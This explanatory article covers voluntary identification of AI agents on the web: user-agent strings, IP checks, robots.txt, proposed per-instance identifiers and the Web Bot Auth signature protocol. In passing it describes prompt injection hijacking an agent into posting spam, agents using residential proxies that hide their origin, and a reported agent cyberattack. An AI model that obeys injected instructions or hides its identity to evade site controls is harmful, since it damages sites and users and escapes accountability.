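# Voluntary identification and labelling of AI agents online

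## What it means for an AI agent to identify itself

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as loading web pages, buying goods or posting messages, towards a goal that a person has set. Websites were designed for human visitors. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), this design assumes that each visitor is one individual who browses at human speed, reads for personal use and is socially and legally accountable for their actions. Most of these assumptions don't hold for agents, and a site often cannot tell when a visitor is an agent.

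Voluntary identification means that whoever runs an AI agent chooses to disclose what it is. The simplest device is a label, which marks an account, a request or a piece of content as coming from an AI agent. An identifier also specifies which agent, company or running copy is acting, so that a site can connect one action with the next. Existing schemes include signatures on web requests, labels on social media accounts, protocols for shopping and a voluntary code under European Union law. These schemes identify different things to different parties.

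### Buying a pair of shoes

Suppose a woman wants running shoes for less than €100 and tells an agent to find and buy a pair. She is the user, and the shop that sells the shoes is the site. The model developer trained the language model that the agent depends on. The agent developer wrote the software that lets the model open pages, keep notes and click buttons. The operator is the company or person who runs the finished agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this party the deployer and points out that it may have developed nothing itself, as when Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into its own products. Often one company is the model developer, agent developer and operator, as OpenAI is for its ChatGPT agent.

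A sixth party is often involved, though the user never notices it. Many sites place a traffic-filtering company in front of their own servers to inspect each request and then pass it on, block it or set the visitor a test. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites a count showing that about 22.7% of websites used the services of one major filtering company, Cloudflare, in May 2026. These companies make policy as well as enforce it. Cloudflare now sorts AI visitors by whether they index pages for search, act for a person or collect training data. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 2026) announced that, for sites newly joining its network from 15 September, Cloudflare would by default block visitors that act for a person or collect training data on pages with advertising. If the shoe-buying agent first consults a review site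 funded by advertising, the filter may block it even though the reviewer never considered whether to admit agents.

### What reaches the shop

Every web request carries an IP address (the number of the internet connection it came from) and headers (short lines of text that describe the request and the program making it). What the shop can learn from these depends heavily on where the agent runs.

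A cloud agent runs on its operator's servers, so the websites it visits receive requests from those servers. Simon Willison, a software developer, sent ChatGPT agent to a page he had made to log the headers of incoming requests. One header in the agent's request, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, listed the sender as the Chrome browser on a Mac, while another listed the operating system as Linux. Neither mentioned an agent, but three other headers contained a digital signature and gave chatgpt.com as its source.

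An agent's IP address may also help identify it, though less reliably than one would expect. In early 2026, Fayolle and her colleagues sent six agents to their own test sites and recorded how each connected. ChatGPT agent always came from a single network, and a commercial address-rating service classed 88% of its addresses as belonging to data centres. Two other cloud agents, BrowserUse and Skyvern, came through 35 and 34 networks respectively, and the same service classed only 1–2% of their addresses as data-centre addresses. Both advertise residential proxies, which relay traffic through connections that look like ordinary household ones.

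A local agent runs on the user's computer or in her browser. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, from Educated Guesswork, describes how this usually works. The agent software sits inside the browser and sends the page's content to the model, which in most cases runs on the model provider's servers. The model returns an instruction, such as to click "add to basket", and the browser carries it out. The shop therefore receives traffic only from the user's computer, never from the model provider's servers. If the agent shares her browsing session, the traffic also carries her cookies, the stored data that lets the shop recognise a logged-in customer. In measurements by Fayolle and colleagues, local agents matched the human testers exactly at the network level, using one network and no data-centre addresses. Wang (2026) observes in *FP-Agent* that such agents are hard to detect because they typically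 drive real browsers and do everyday tasks.

It is also harder to say who operates a local agent than a cloud agent, whose operator is clear. The user starts the local agent on her own computer, but a company wrote it, supplies the model's answers and can update the software remotely. Educated Guesswork reports that much of the appeal hearing in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity was about whether the user or Perplexity was accessing Amazon's shop. If the user chooses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no company needs to be involved in running the agent while it shops.

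### What a label can answer, and for whom

An online shop might ask whether a visitor is an AI, which agent it is and who operates it, or whom it is acting for. People tend to call all of these questions of "identity", but answering one may not answer the others.

A bare label shows only whether an AI is involved. Chan and colleagues distinguish this kind of identifier from one for a particular agent. The signature that Willison recorded also ties the request to OpenAI's service, but the shop learns nothing from it about the woman who wants the shoes. Similarly, according to *IP egress ranges*, the network addresses that OpenAI publishes identify traffic from its network but no specific user. When the woman uses her local agent instead, the shop knows from the cookies exactly whose account is in use, but it has no sign that software is using the account, and the cookies don't prove that she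 approved this purchase. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, also distinguishes knowing which company runs a bot from knowing which user authorised it, and looks to payment protocols for the second.

What an agent needs to disclose depends on how the information will be used. One use is deciding which agents to admit. Chan and colleagues suggest that a site could refuse any agent that lacks certain security guarantees. A shop may also welcome agents that buy and turn away those that copy its whole catalogue. To do this, it has to know which agent it is dealing with, because knowing only that a visitor is an AI would not distinguish a paying customer's assistant from a scraper.

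Tracing harm to those responsible requires more information. Chan and colleagues imagine a regulator who receives reports of an agent running financial scams. The regulator takes the identifier from the transactions, looks up the record of who built and runs the agent, and asks the operator to investigate or shut it down. If the fault lies with the user's instructions, the regulator must also be able to identify the user.

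Identification is also meant to protect people who would otherwise mistake machine activity for human opinion. Suppose the agent posts an enthusiastic review after the shoes arrive, and thousands of other agents do the same. A reader who counts the reviews will be wrong about how many people liked the shoes. That reader needs to know that no person wrote these reviews, and has little use for the operator's name.

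He also needs to be able to see the label. A person reads words or a badge on a screen, while a filter processes a field in a request before any page exists. Chan and colleagues accordingly treat an identifier's form and its visibility as separate design decisions. A watermark might suit an image, a header might suit a request to a service, and the mark on a payment might be visible to the bank, the other party or both. The reader of the review never sees the header that satisfies the shop's filter unless the site turns it into something visible, and the filter can't use a badge on the reviewer's profile because it processes only requests.

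### Names, addresses and requests to keep out

Websites had ways of recognising automated visitors long before AI agents existed. The oldest is the user agent string, the header in which a program names itself. Any program can send any text there, so a scraper can falsely identify itself as Chrome or as OpenAI's crawler.

A user-agent string can also mislead without any dishonest intent. Sites long ago began checking the string for familiar names and withholding features from browsers they did not recognise, so browser makers added their rivals' names. Chrome's string still contains "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari", and the small browser Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's string, as Educated Guesswork recounts. An agent that drives a Chrome-type browser has the same reason to present itself as Chrome, because pages may not display properly otherwise. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message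 Signatures for automated traffic*, call the string overloaded because the operator wants it both to get the page rendered and to distinguish the agent. The operator can include both names, but anyone can copy the resulting string.

Sites therefore check the name an agent gives against the IP address its request comes from, which is harder to fake than text. OpenAI, for example, publishes a separate list of IP addresses for each of its crawlers, and a request that uses a crawler's name but comes from an address not on its list is suspect. However, an operator may rent machines from a cloud company that also rents to others, and may share addresses with them. The address ranges also change as the infrastructure does. Buying a dedicated block is expensive, and the block may come with a reputation from its previous users. The method fails for a local agent, because its requests come from the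 customer's own address.

The third device, robots.txt, is a file in which a site asks automated visitors to keep out of some or all of its pages; one line might name "ExampleBot" and the next disallow a folder. Martijn Koster devised it in 1994. The formal standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, says that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The request also depends on crawlers identifying themselves, because a crawler chooses its own name and then looks for that name in the file. Srinivasan mentions reports that AI companies renamed their scrapers after the old names had been added to blocklists.

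The robots.txt standard addresses crawlers, which visit pages without a user's request, and it is unclear whether an agent carrying out a user's task counts as one. OpenAI lets sites use robots.txt to refuse its training and search crawlers. But it says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, the name under which ChatGPT fetches a page that somebody has asked about, because a user initiated the visit. A shop could therefore write its robots.txt file correctly and still have no control over an agent that a customer sends to buy something.

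### How a digital signature works

An operator and a site could agree on a password, but an operator whose agents may visit any online shop would need a separate password for each one, and every shop would have to protect its copy. Public-key cryptography avoids this by replacing the shared password with a pair of keys, one private and one public.

The operator generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, which are in effect very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the operator's software feeds the message and the private key into a formula that produces a string of characters called the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then run a check, which succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message, so changing even one character makes it fail. Computing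 the private key from the public key is infeasible in practice, so the shop can verify signatures but cannot forge them, and neither could someone who stole the shop's data.

In the shoe errand, the operator posts its public key at a web address it controls. When the agent requests a page, its software signs a short text containing the shop's domain name and the period for which the signature is valid, then sends the signature and the key's address. The shop or its filtering company fetches the key and checks the signature. The signature in Willison's log was valid for one hour. Web Bot Auth, the draft internet standard for signed requests from automated visitors, specifies the details.

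Srinivasan compares the change to replacing a man in costume who shouts that he is a policeman with an officer whose badge people can look up. The comparison works for forgery but otherwise somewhat overstates what a signature shows, because a police force vets the officers who carry its badges, whereas anyone with a web address can publish a key. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google and wrote the draft standard, say a valid signature proves only that someone holding a key from that address signed the message. It does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request, and an operator can abandon one address and start again at another. An agent with valid signatures may still buy the shoes with a stolen card. But the shop can tell when it is dealing with the same party as last week, and can hold that party's past conduct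 against it.

### Degrees of voluntariness

In the simplest sense, identification is voluntary when it depends only on the operator's preference. Meunier and Major's draft standard starts from this sense. A client may sign its requests or leave them unsigned, and a site may treat signed and unsigned requests as it likes.

The second half of that sentence allows for identification that is less voluntary. A site can make identification a condition of access. Amazon's complaint against Perplexity, quoted in Educated Guesswork, states that its Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves transparently. An operator may still decline, but then it must stay away or risk a block and a lawsuit. How much choice this leaves depends on who sets the condition. An agent can do without one shoe shop, but it would have little choice if a large filtering company imposed the same condition on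 every site it filters traffic for.

Some voluntary codes of practice are tied to a law. The law imposes a duty, and the code describes a way to meet it. Signing the code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies, but a company that does not sign still has the duty. The European Union's code on marking and labelling AI-generated content is an example.

At the far end, identification is not voluntary, because the law requires it directly rather than through a code. Chan and colleagues refer to existing bot disclosure laws and suggest that a regulator could likewise require AI agents to identify themselves as non-human when they deal with people. In practice, this shares a weakness with the most voluntary scheme, since the operator still has to attach the mark, and someone running an agent on a home computer can leave it off.

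## The 2024 proposal to give AI agents identifiers

The signature on a web request shows whose key signed it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and his co-authors proposed a more specific identifier for each running copy of an agent, which a site could record and later use to trace what that copy did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, January 2024) introduced these identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, June 2024) developed the identifier in detail. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) placed it within a larger set of shared systems that agents might need, much as the web needs encrypted connections. The papers rely on scenarios and analogies, and none reports a trial.

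### Why each running copy gets its own identifier

The 2024 proposal defines an instance as a running copy of an AI system with a particular user and history of interaction. One chat session with ChatGPT is an instance, and opening a new chat starts another. Two instances of the same system can behave quite differently if their users give them different instructions, one malfunctions, or an attacker hijacks one. A common way to hijack an agent is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

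Suppose 10,000 people use the same shopping agent, and one copy starts posting spam after reading a web page with malicious instructions planted in it. A site that knows only the operator's name must either tolerate the spam or block all 10,000 copies. Other credentials don't help much, because a user account doesn't distinguish between the agents one person runs, and an API token (the password-like string a program sends to a service) works only with the service that issued it. Instance-level identifiers also help with sub-agents. When an agent hands parts of a task to identical copies of itself, investigators need these identifiers to attribute each action to the copy that took it, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

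Software can be copied partway through a task, which makes instances harder to count than people. Chan and colleagues decide hard cases by asking which past events could affect an instance's behaviour. A saved session that a user reloads keeps its identifier, because earlier incidents could still affect what it does. If the user asks for a second answer to the same question and continues both conversations, there are two instances, each with a link to the instance they both came from. Operators cannot detect every case. A user who pastes an old conversation into a new session gets a new identifier without the earlier history. A user who combines models from two operators in their own software creates an agent that neither operator knows about.

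*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the law of AI agents, distinguishes "thin" identification, which traces an agent to the human responsible for it, from "thick" identification, which ties an identifier to a lasting set of goals so that the law could hold the agent itself liable. Instance identifiers suit the thin purpose because a session has no reputation to lose after it ends, but the person who started it does.

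### What the identifier contains and who can read it

In its simplest form, the identifier is a code shared by every instance of a system, followed by a colon and a code unique to the instance. Its usefulness depends on the information that the operator attaches or links to it. Chan and colleagues compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which is used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident records. They tentatively suggest linking to a system card (the developer's document describing the system), a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created.

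An earlier paper by Chan and colleagues had described a fuller "agent card", which could list the agent's goal, its tools and permissions, whether a person or another agent started it, and who its user, developers and computing provider are. They warned that a more detailed card is also more intrusive, and wanted the amount of detail to rise with the risk of the activity.

The operator issues the identifier, because it runs the agent, can usually tell when a session starts and can add text to each outgoing request. The site receives the identifier with the request. The user might find it behind an icon in the chat window, and another agent could ask for it before doing business. Auditors and regulators would get it later from these parties' records. Different readers could see different information. If the identifier includes the user's verified name, perhaps only the authorities should be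 able to see the name.

Someone could cheat by altering an ID in transit, forging one in an operator's name or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To stop a genuine ID from being attached to a different agent, the proposal suggests binding the ID to the particular output, as the C2PA standard binds a record of origin to an image. These measures establish who wrote the information, but it may still be wrong or out of date. According to the proposal, as of April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from its first release.

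### Tracing a complaint

The following example is close to one in *IDs for AI Systems*. A woman runs an agent that gathers recommendations from shops, search engines and discussion forums, and it presents its identifier to each. A prompt injection on one page causes the agent to post spam on a forum. After a member complains, the forum looks up the identifier stored with the post, blocks that instance of the agent and reports it to the operator named in the ID.

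Other sites report the same identifier, so the operator can tell that what each site saw as one odd visitor was a single instance. It examines the session, finds the injected instruction, shuts the agent down and tells the user, whose name the forum never needs. If she ordered the spam herself, the operator can connect the instance to her account, and the police can ask for that record, with a warrant where the law requires one.

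Without identifiers, the forum could still revoke the agent's API token or block its IP address, but the agent could carry on elsewhere. In the proposal's other, harder tracing case, a man tells an agent to make scam calls, and it starts several sub-agents, some through other operators. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and then to the man.

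Chan and colleagues say identifiers might only save time, since the police could also ask internet providers to trace the IP addresses. A 2026 case also suggests that agents can be traced without identifiers. OpenAI agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the attack was eventually traced to OpenAI even though, as Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) write, the infrastructure to identify and track agents was still lacking. They expect a malicious operator who covers its tracks to be harder to find, but such an operator is also the least likely to attach identifiers.

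### Why anyone would adopt them

Identifiers take effort from the operator and mostly benefit other people, so the proposal predicts that pressure to adopt them will come from the parties that agents deal with. A bank wants to screen out agents likely to make mistaken transfers, and to have someone to pursue if money goes missing. A business may want assurance that nobody has hijacked the agent it is negotiating with. These parties can reward identification without banning anonymous agents. The proposal recommends that payment services experiment with limiting how many requests an agent without an identifier can make. A site could also let identified agents skip the CAPTCHA puzzles meant to keep software out.

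Chan and colleagues would focus incentives for adopting identifiers on large payments and on services for contacting people, such as telephone lines and messaging, where agents can do the most damage. They doubt that a universal requirement would be justified. They add that identifiers could help meet the existing duty under EU law to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

The proposal models voluntary adoption on HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, which became the norm without central enforcement. Browsers warned visitors about sites that lacked it, and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, issued free certificates automatically. The comparison is too favourable to agent identifiers in one respect, because a browser can always detect whether a site uses HTTPS, but a site can penalise an unidentified agent only if it can tell that the visitor is an agent.

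The 2024 proposal offered a partial answer to how agents could be made to carry identifiers. Agents handled ordinary web pages badly and worked better through interfaces built for software, where a site could require an identifier. By 2025 its authors were warning that agents might soon manage human interfaces too, which made adopting identifiers urgent. Agents now use ordinary browsers, so sites have much less leverage to require identifiers.

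A voluntary badge may also attract untrustworthy applicants. The 2025 paper cites research by Benjamin Edelman on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Edelman found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### Theft, targeting and non-participation

If attackers steal identifiers that sites trust, innocent users may take the blame for spam or fraud. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence. Users can also lend their identifiers, or use an identified agent to buy something for a person whose own agent the shop would refuse, much as adults buy alcohol for minors.

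An identifier also makes an agent easier to attack. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with leaked logs could identify the most valuable agents, see which sites they visit often and plant malicious instructions there. Advertisers and political campaigns could follow a long-running agent from site to site, as they follow people with cookies, and learn enough about its user to try to influence what the agent buys or recommends.

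Anyone can stay out of the scheme by choosing an operator that issues no identifiers or by running an agent at home. *IDs for AI Systems* leaves home-run agents to future work, but suggests that a free service modelled on Let's Encrypt could issue identifiers to their users. This would help hobbyists whom sites might otherwise shut out, but it would do little about fraudsters. *IDs for AI Systems* accepts that voluntary standards might reveal nothing about malicious use.

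### The objection that identifiers enable mass surveillance

A system for tracing agents can also trace the people who use them. If agents book a woman's medical appointments, buy her books and write to her friends, a record of their activity also documents those parts of her life. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that agents may be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through operators, and that governments or operators could abuse that position. Checking an agent's safety can be as invasive as tracking it, since a third party may have to read the agent's whole interaction history to certify that it is free of prompt injections.

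Identifiers that allow surveillance can also be used to control people. Once banks, shops and telephone companies all refuse agents without approved identifiers, whoever can withdraw an identifier can shut the agent's user out of much of daily life.

The proposal includes several safeguards. The identifier would not name anyone, and each new session would get a new one. Investigators would see only the information they need for their purpose, and would learn a user's identity only after showing a compelling need. A trusted intermediary could hold the link between agent and person, much as internet providers hold the link between an IP address and a customer. Sites would ask for identifiers mainly where the stakes are high, and would still serve agents that had none.

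These measures should work fairly well against shops and advertisers while sessions are short. They work less well for an agent that keeps one identifier for months. The links between parent and child instances that help the police would also help anyone else who could read them. The measures are much weaker against a state, which can compel operators and intermediaries to hand over the information they hold.

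China has built a national system that tests the idea of an intermediary, with public launch scheduled for the third quarter of 2026. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the state bodies involved, describe the design in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. A person verifies her identity once and then registers each agent's public key. The Ministry of Public Security holds her identity but has no record of which agents are hers, while the State Information Center holds the link to each agent without her identity. Platforms and trading partners receive neither the identity nor the link, so they can deal with an agent that has a verified owner without learning who the owner is.

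This protects owners from companies. But only procedure, not cryptography, separates the two agencies, and He and colleagues say that a state able to compel both can identify the owner. They argue in defence of the design that compelling both agencies leaves a record in each. How much this protects the owner depends on whether a court or anyone else can act on the record.

The objection is therefore strongest where people cannot refuse an identifier. In Chan's version, their best protection against state control is that they can send an agent without one and still get service. Fraudsters have the same option, so a serious incident would create pressure to remove it.

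### What existed by late 2026

The principle had wide support by 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which Chan and more than 100 others contributed, lists traceable identity as one of its ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

The working systems mostly identified operators or long-lived agents. Some operators signed their web requests. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, had run an Agent Name Service since November 2025. The service builds on the domain name system and can log when an agent's identity is registered, changed or revoked, according to an announcement by GoDaddy and HOL. ERC-8004, a protocol on the Ethereum blockchain, comes closer to the linked records that Chan and his co-authors proposed. It has separate registries for identities, feedback from earlier clients and independent checks of an agent's work, according to Biometric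 Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. Such registration is more suitable for a service that wants customers to find it than for a session that ends after one purchase.

A general system for tracing instances across sites and operators did not yet exist. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had listed instance identifiers among proposals still at an early stage. Hadfield, also a co-author of the 2025 paper, published a new design with Hendrycks and Wu in August 2026. The design has a registry give each agent a pseudonymous identifier tied to a legal person, and a neutral third party can hold the sensitive data until due process requires its release. Hadfield and colleagues still list tracking copied, split and merged agents as a requirement for such systems.

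In October the US standards agency NIST published ten design tenets, under which every agent should be traceable to whoever launched it. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledged that current standards and technology do not fully meet the tenets.

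## How Web Bot Auth lets agents sign their web requests

Web Bot Auth is the one operator-identification scheme that OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Meta have all begun to use. It signs requests using HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard from February 2024 for signing parts of a web message. It narrows that standard's many options and adds a way for a site to find the right key.

Meunier and Major work under two constraints in their September 2026 draft. Signing has to be simple for both operators and sites, and an agent must be able to sign a request to a site that has never dealt with its operator. A site now searches its logs for an IP address and a user agent string. With signatures, it could instead search for a web address it has verified.

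### From key pair to signed request

After generating its key pair, the operator puts the public key in a key directory, a small file on its own domain. The file's path is always `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, so a site that knows the domain can find it. Each entry contains a public key and a key ID, and may include the dates between which the key is valid. The key ID is a fingerprint computed from the public key, so anyone can recompute it and the operator can't make one up.

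For each request, the agent's software must sign the site's domain or the page's full address, along with the `Signature-Agent` header, which points to the key directory. It must also sign the time, an expiry time, the key ID and the tag `web-bot-auth`, which distinguishes these signatures from ones made for other purposes. The operator may have the software sign more, such as the page's path. The software sends the `Signature-Agent` header with two others. `Signature-Input` lists what the software signed, and `Signature` holds the signature.

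When the request arrives, the site fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection and picks out the key with the matching ID. It keeps a copy of the directory to avoid fetching it for every request. A filtering company can do this for many sites using one copy.

The site must store each key with the address it came from. If it looked up keys by ID alone, a fraudster could publish a key on his own domain, then use it to sign a request that names chatgpt.com as the source. The site would find the fraudster's key in its store, verify the signature and credit the request to OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't stop this by changing its keys, because the site would never fetch OpenAI's directory.

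Sometimes a site can't complete the check, for example because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified, not as invalidly signed, and to fall back on their usual ways of judging bots. A site may also answer an unsigned request with an error and ask the visitor to sign.

### A signed request from ChatGPT agent

The table shows the signature headers from a real request that Willison logged on 4 August 2025, with long values shortened.

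| Part of the request | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | `"https://chatgpt.com"` | The domain that holds the key directory |
| `Signature-Input`: signed parts | `"@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent"` | The site's domain, the type of request, the path of the page and the header in the row above |
| `created` | `1754340838` | The time of signing in seconds since the start of 1970, which is 20:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025 |
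| `expires` | `1754344438` | The expiry time, one hour later |
| `keyid` | `otMqcjr1…` | The fingerprint of the key |
| `nonce` | `_8jbGwfL…` | A random value for this request only |
| `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | The purpose of the signature |
| `alg` | `ed25519` | The signature method |
| `Signature` | `1AxfqHoc…` | The signature, 64 bytes long |

To check the signature, a server first rebuilds the text that OpenAI's software signed. Each signed part goes on its own line, in the order that `Signature-Input` lists them:

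```
"@authority": simonwillison.net
"@method": GET
"@path": /test-url-context
"signature-agent": "https://chatgpt.com"
"@signature-params": [the list of parts, the times, the key ID and so on]
```

The signature also covers the expiry time in the last line, so nobody can extend it. To check the signature, the server needs the public key. *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, by the security company Castle, reproduces OpenAI's key directory, and the key there has the same ID as the one in Willison's log.

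In the final step, Ed25519 uses points on an elliptic curve, which software can add together and multiply by whole numbers. The private key yields a secret number *a*, and the public key is the point *A* = *aB*, where *B* is a fixed public point. To sign a text, the software derives a one-time secret number *r* and computes *R* = *rB*. It then computes *S* = *r* + *ha*, where *h* is a number derived from *R*, *A* and the text. The signature consists of *R* and *S*.

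The server computes *h* itself and tests whether *SB* = *R* + *hA*. If the signature is genuine, both sides equal *rB* + *haB*. If anyone has changed a character of the text, *h* differs and the test fails. A forger would need *a*, and there is no practical way to recover *a* from *A*.

Mistakes in rebuilding the text also make the test fail. The ticket seller SeatGeek, which built its own check for ChatGPT agent's signatures, warns of several such mistakes, including putting the query (the part of a web address after the question mark) in the path and assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. Its engineers found mismatches by running real requests through Cloudflare's software and comparing the results.

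The current draft requires a label before the address in the `Signature-Agent` header. The label lets one request carry signatures from several parties, such as an agent and the rented browser it uses. Sites may still accept the older, unlabelled form that ChatGPT agent sent.

### What the time limit and the nonce prevent

A signature is text in a header, so anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to another request. Encryption hides it from outsiders in transit, but the site, the company that filters its traffic and anyone with access to their logs can read it. Because the signature covers the domain of the site being visited, a dishonest shop cannot use an agent's signature at a different shop.

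If the operator signs only the domain, a thief who copies the signature can reuse it for any page and any type of request on that site until it expires. ChatGPT agent's signature also covered the type of request and the path, so a copy would have worked only for fetching the same page, and only for an hour.

Meunier and Major recommend a signature lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. With a very short lifetime, a request may fail if the agent's clock and the site's clock disagree.

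A site can prevent reuse during that lifetime by recording each nonce it receives and refusing any request that repeats one. To do this reliably, a filtering company would have to keep a single record across all its servers and update it with every request. Rijo reports that Cloudflare doesn't check for repeated nonces, which is why it wants signatures to expire so quickly. In their June 2026 draft, Meunier and Major said agents should include a nonce and recommended 64 random bytes. Their September version leaves the matter to the underlying standard.

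Neither measure stops a thief who steals the private key from signing new requests. The protocol has no way to revoke a key. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but each site will keep accepting it until the site's stored copy of the directory expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. The operator keeps its reputation when it replaces a key, because sites recognise the operator by the address of its directory rather than by the key.

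### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key in the named directory signed those parts of the request. Whoever runs the domain controls the fixed path, so the site can also tie the key to the domain. The signature in Willison's log therefore connects the request to the owner of chatgpt.com. The site needs another source to establish that the owner is OpenAI, and the signature is not evidence that the owner behaves well.

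The signature also doesn't show that an AI is acting. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group for the protocol. The group's charter, in *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers search crawlers, web archivers and link checkers as well as AI agents. All of them use the same tag, and a simple script can produce the same headers as an agent. A site can infer that an AI is involved only from what it knows about the signer.

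The charter excludes identifying the end user. Meunier and Major also advise against tying a key to a particular person, because sites could then use the key to track that person. In the shoe errand, the shop can't tell the woman's copy of the agent from anyone else's. The signature alone therefore doesn't prevent one hijacked copy from getting every copy blocked, which is the problem Chan's instance identifiers address.

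The protocol does not require an agent to sign the body of a request, which contains the details of an order, such as the shoe size and delivery address. An operator can add a fingerprint of the body and sign that. Otherwise, the signature does not cover those details, though the encrypted connection still protects them in transit.

Meunier and Major point out that a site can't conclude from a missing signature that the visitor is automated, human or hiding something. Agents that run on a user's computer rarely sign their requests, because they have no safe place to keep a company's private key. The charter doesn't cover methods of detecting bots that don't take part.

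### A card that describes the agent

A verified domain is of limited use to a site that knows nothing else about it. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Amazon, propose a file in which the operator describes its agent. Their June 2026 draft was an individual proposal that the working group had not adopted.

The card can give the agent's name, a contact address, the user agent string sites should expect, and the name sites should use for the agent in robots.txt. It can also show which robots.txt rules the agent follows, what the operator does with the content it collects, and how many requests per second a site should expect. Another field marks the agent as a "fetcher", which acts on a user's request, or a "crawler", which scans on its own. Nearly all the fields are optional.

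For the shoe errand, the operator might publish a card that describes a fetcher with a low request rate. If the shop then received hundreds of signed requests a second, it would have reason to suspect that the operator had misdescribed the agent or lost control of its key. Other parts of the card are harder to test, because the shop can't see, for example, whether the operator later trains a model on the product descriptions.

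The card covers much less than the one Chan and colleagues proposed. It describes a service as a whole and has no fields for the running copy, the user, the agent's permissions or past incidents.

In this proposal, a registry is a text file that lists the addresses of cards, one per line. Anyone can publish a registry on an ordinary file server, and each site can choose which registries to trust. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that someone could enter another party's details, and they tell sites to reject cards with invalid signatures. The proposal is unfinished. Its privacy section so far covers only records of who fetches a registry, and the format for limiting an agent's request rate has not yet been specified.

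### Who signs

Rijo dates Cloudflare's original proposal to 15 May 2025, and Meunier submitted the first draft standard the same month. Cloudflare began using the protocol well before the IETF took it up. From 1 July 2025, it accepted signatures as proof of identity from bots applying to its verified list and promised those applicants faster approval. The same day, it began testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for access, which requires identifying each crawler.

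ChatGPT agent was an early signer. According to DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, OpenAI announced the signing on 25 July 2025, ten days before Willison logged his request. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that the agent signs every outgoing request. Willison's log and SeatGeek's work independently confirm that the signatures are real and that a site can check them, but a few observed requests can't establish that OpenAI signs every one.

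OpenAI later extended signing to the Cloud browser in its ChatGPT Work product. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, these requests also name chatgpt.com, and Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel recognise them under their existing entries for ChatGPT agent. A site that uses those entries therefore applies the same rule to both products, even though their abilities differ. At launch, the Cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments.

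Amazon's cloud business AWS followed in October 2025 with a preview of Web Bot Auth in AgentCore Browser, a browser that customers rent to run their own agents. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025), AWS promises that agents will face fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that stop bots. AWS generates the keys and handles registration with Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN, so customers don't have to apply to each company.

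AWS customers have to switch signing on, according to AWS's *BrowserSigningConfigInput*. AWS also warns that signing depends on an extension in the default browser context, so it doesn't work in new windows or contexts that the customer's code opens. Even a correctly signed request may still be met with a puzzle. According to *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, Akamai checks the signature but lets each site decide whether to admit, challenge, delay or block the visitor.

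AgentCore's signatures also identify the customer poorly. Rijo reported in September 2026 that AWS signed requests with the service's own key and planned to give customers separate keys. With the shared key, a shopping assistant and a price scraper that both rent AgentCore's browser would appear to be Amazon's.

Agents on Google's servers browse for users under the name Google-Agent. PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity* gives Project Mariner, Google's experimental browser agent, as an example. Google-Agent's user agent string includes its name, unlike ChatGPT agent's in Willison's log. Google added Google-Agent to its documentation on 20 March 2026 and instructions for checking its signatures on 4 May, according to its *Changelog*.

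According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, under the address agent.bot.goog, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses. Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent* reports that Google-Agent does not follow robots.txt, so a site may need to recognise its requests to refuse them.

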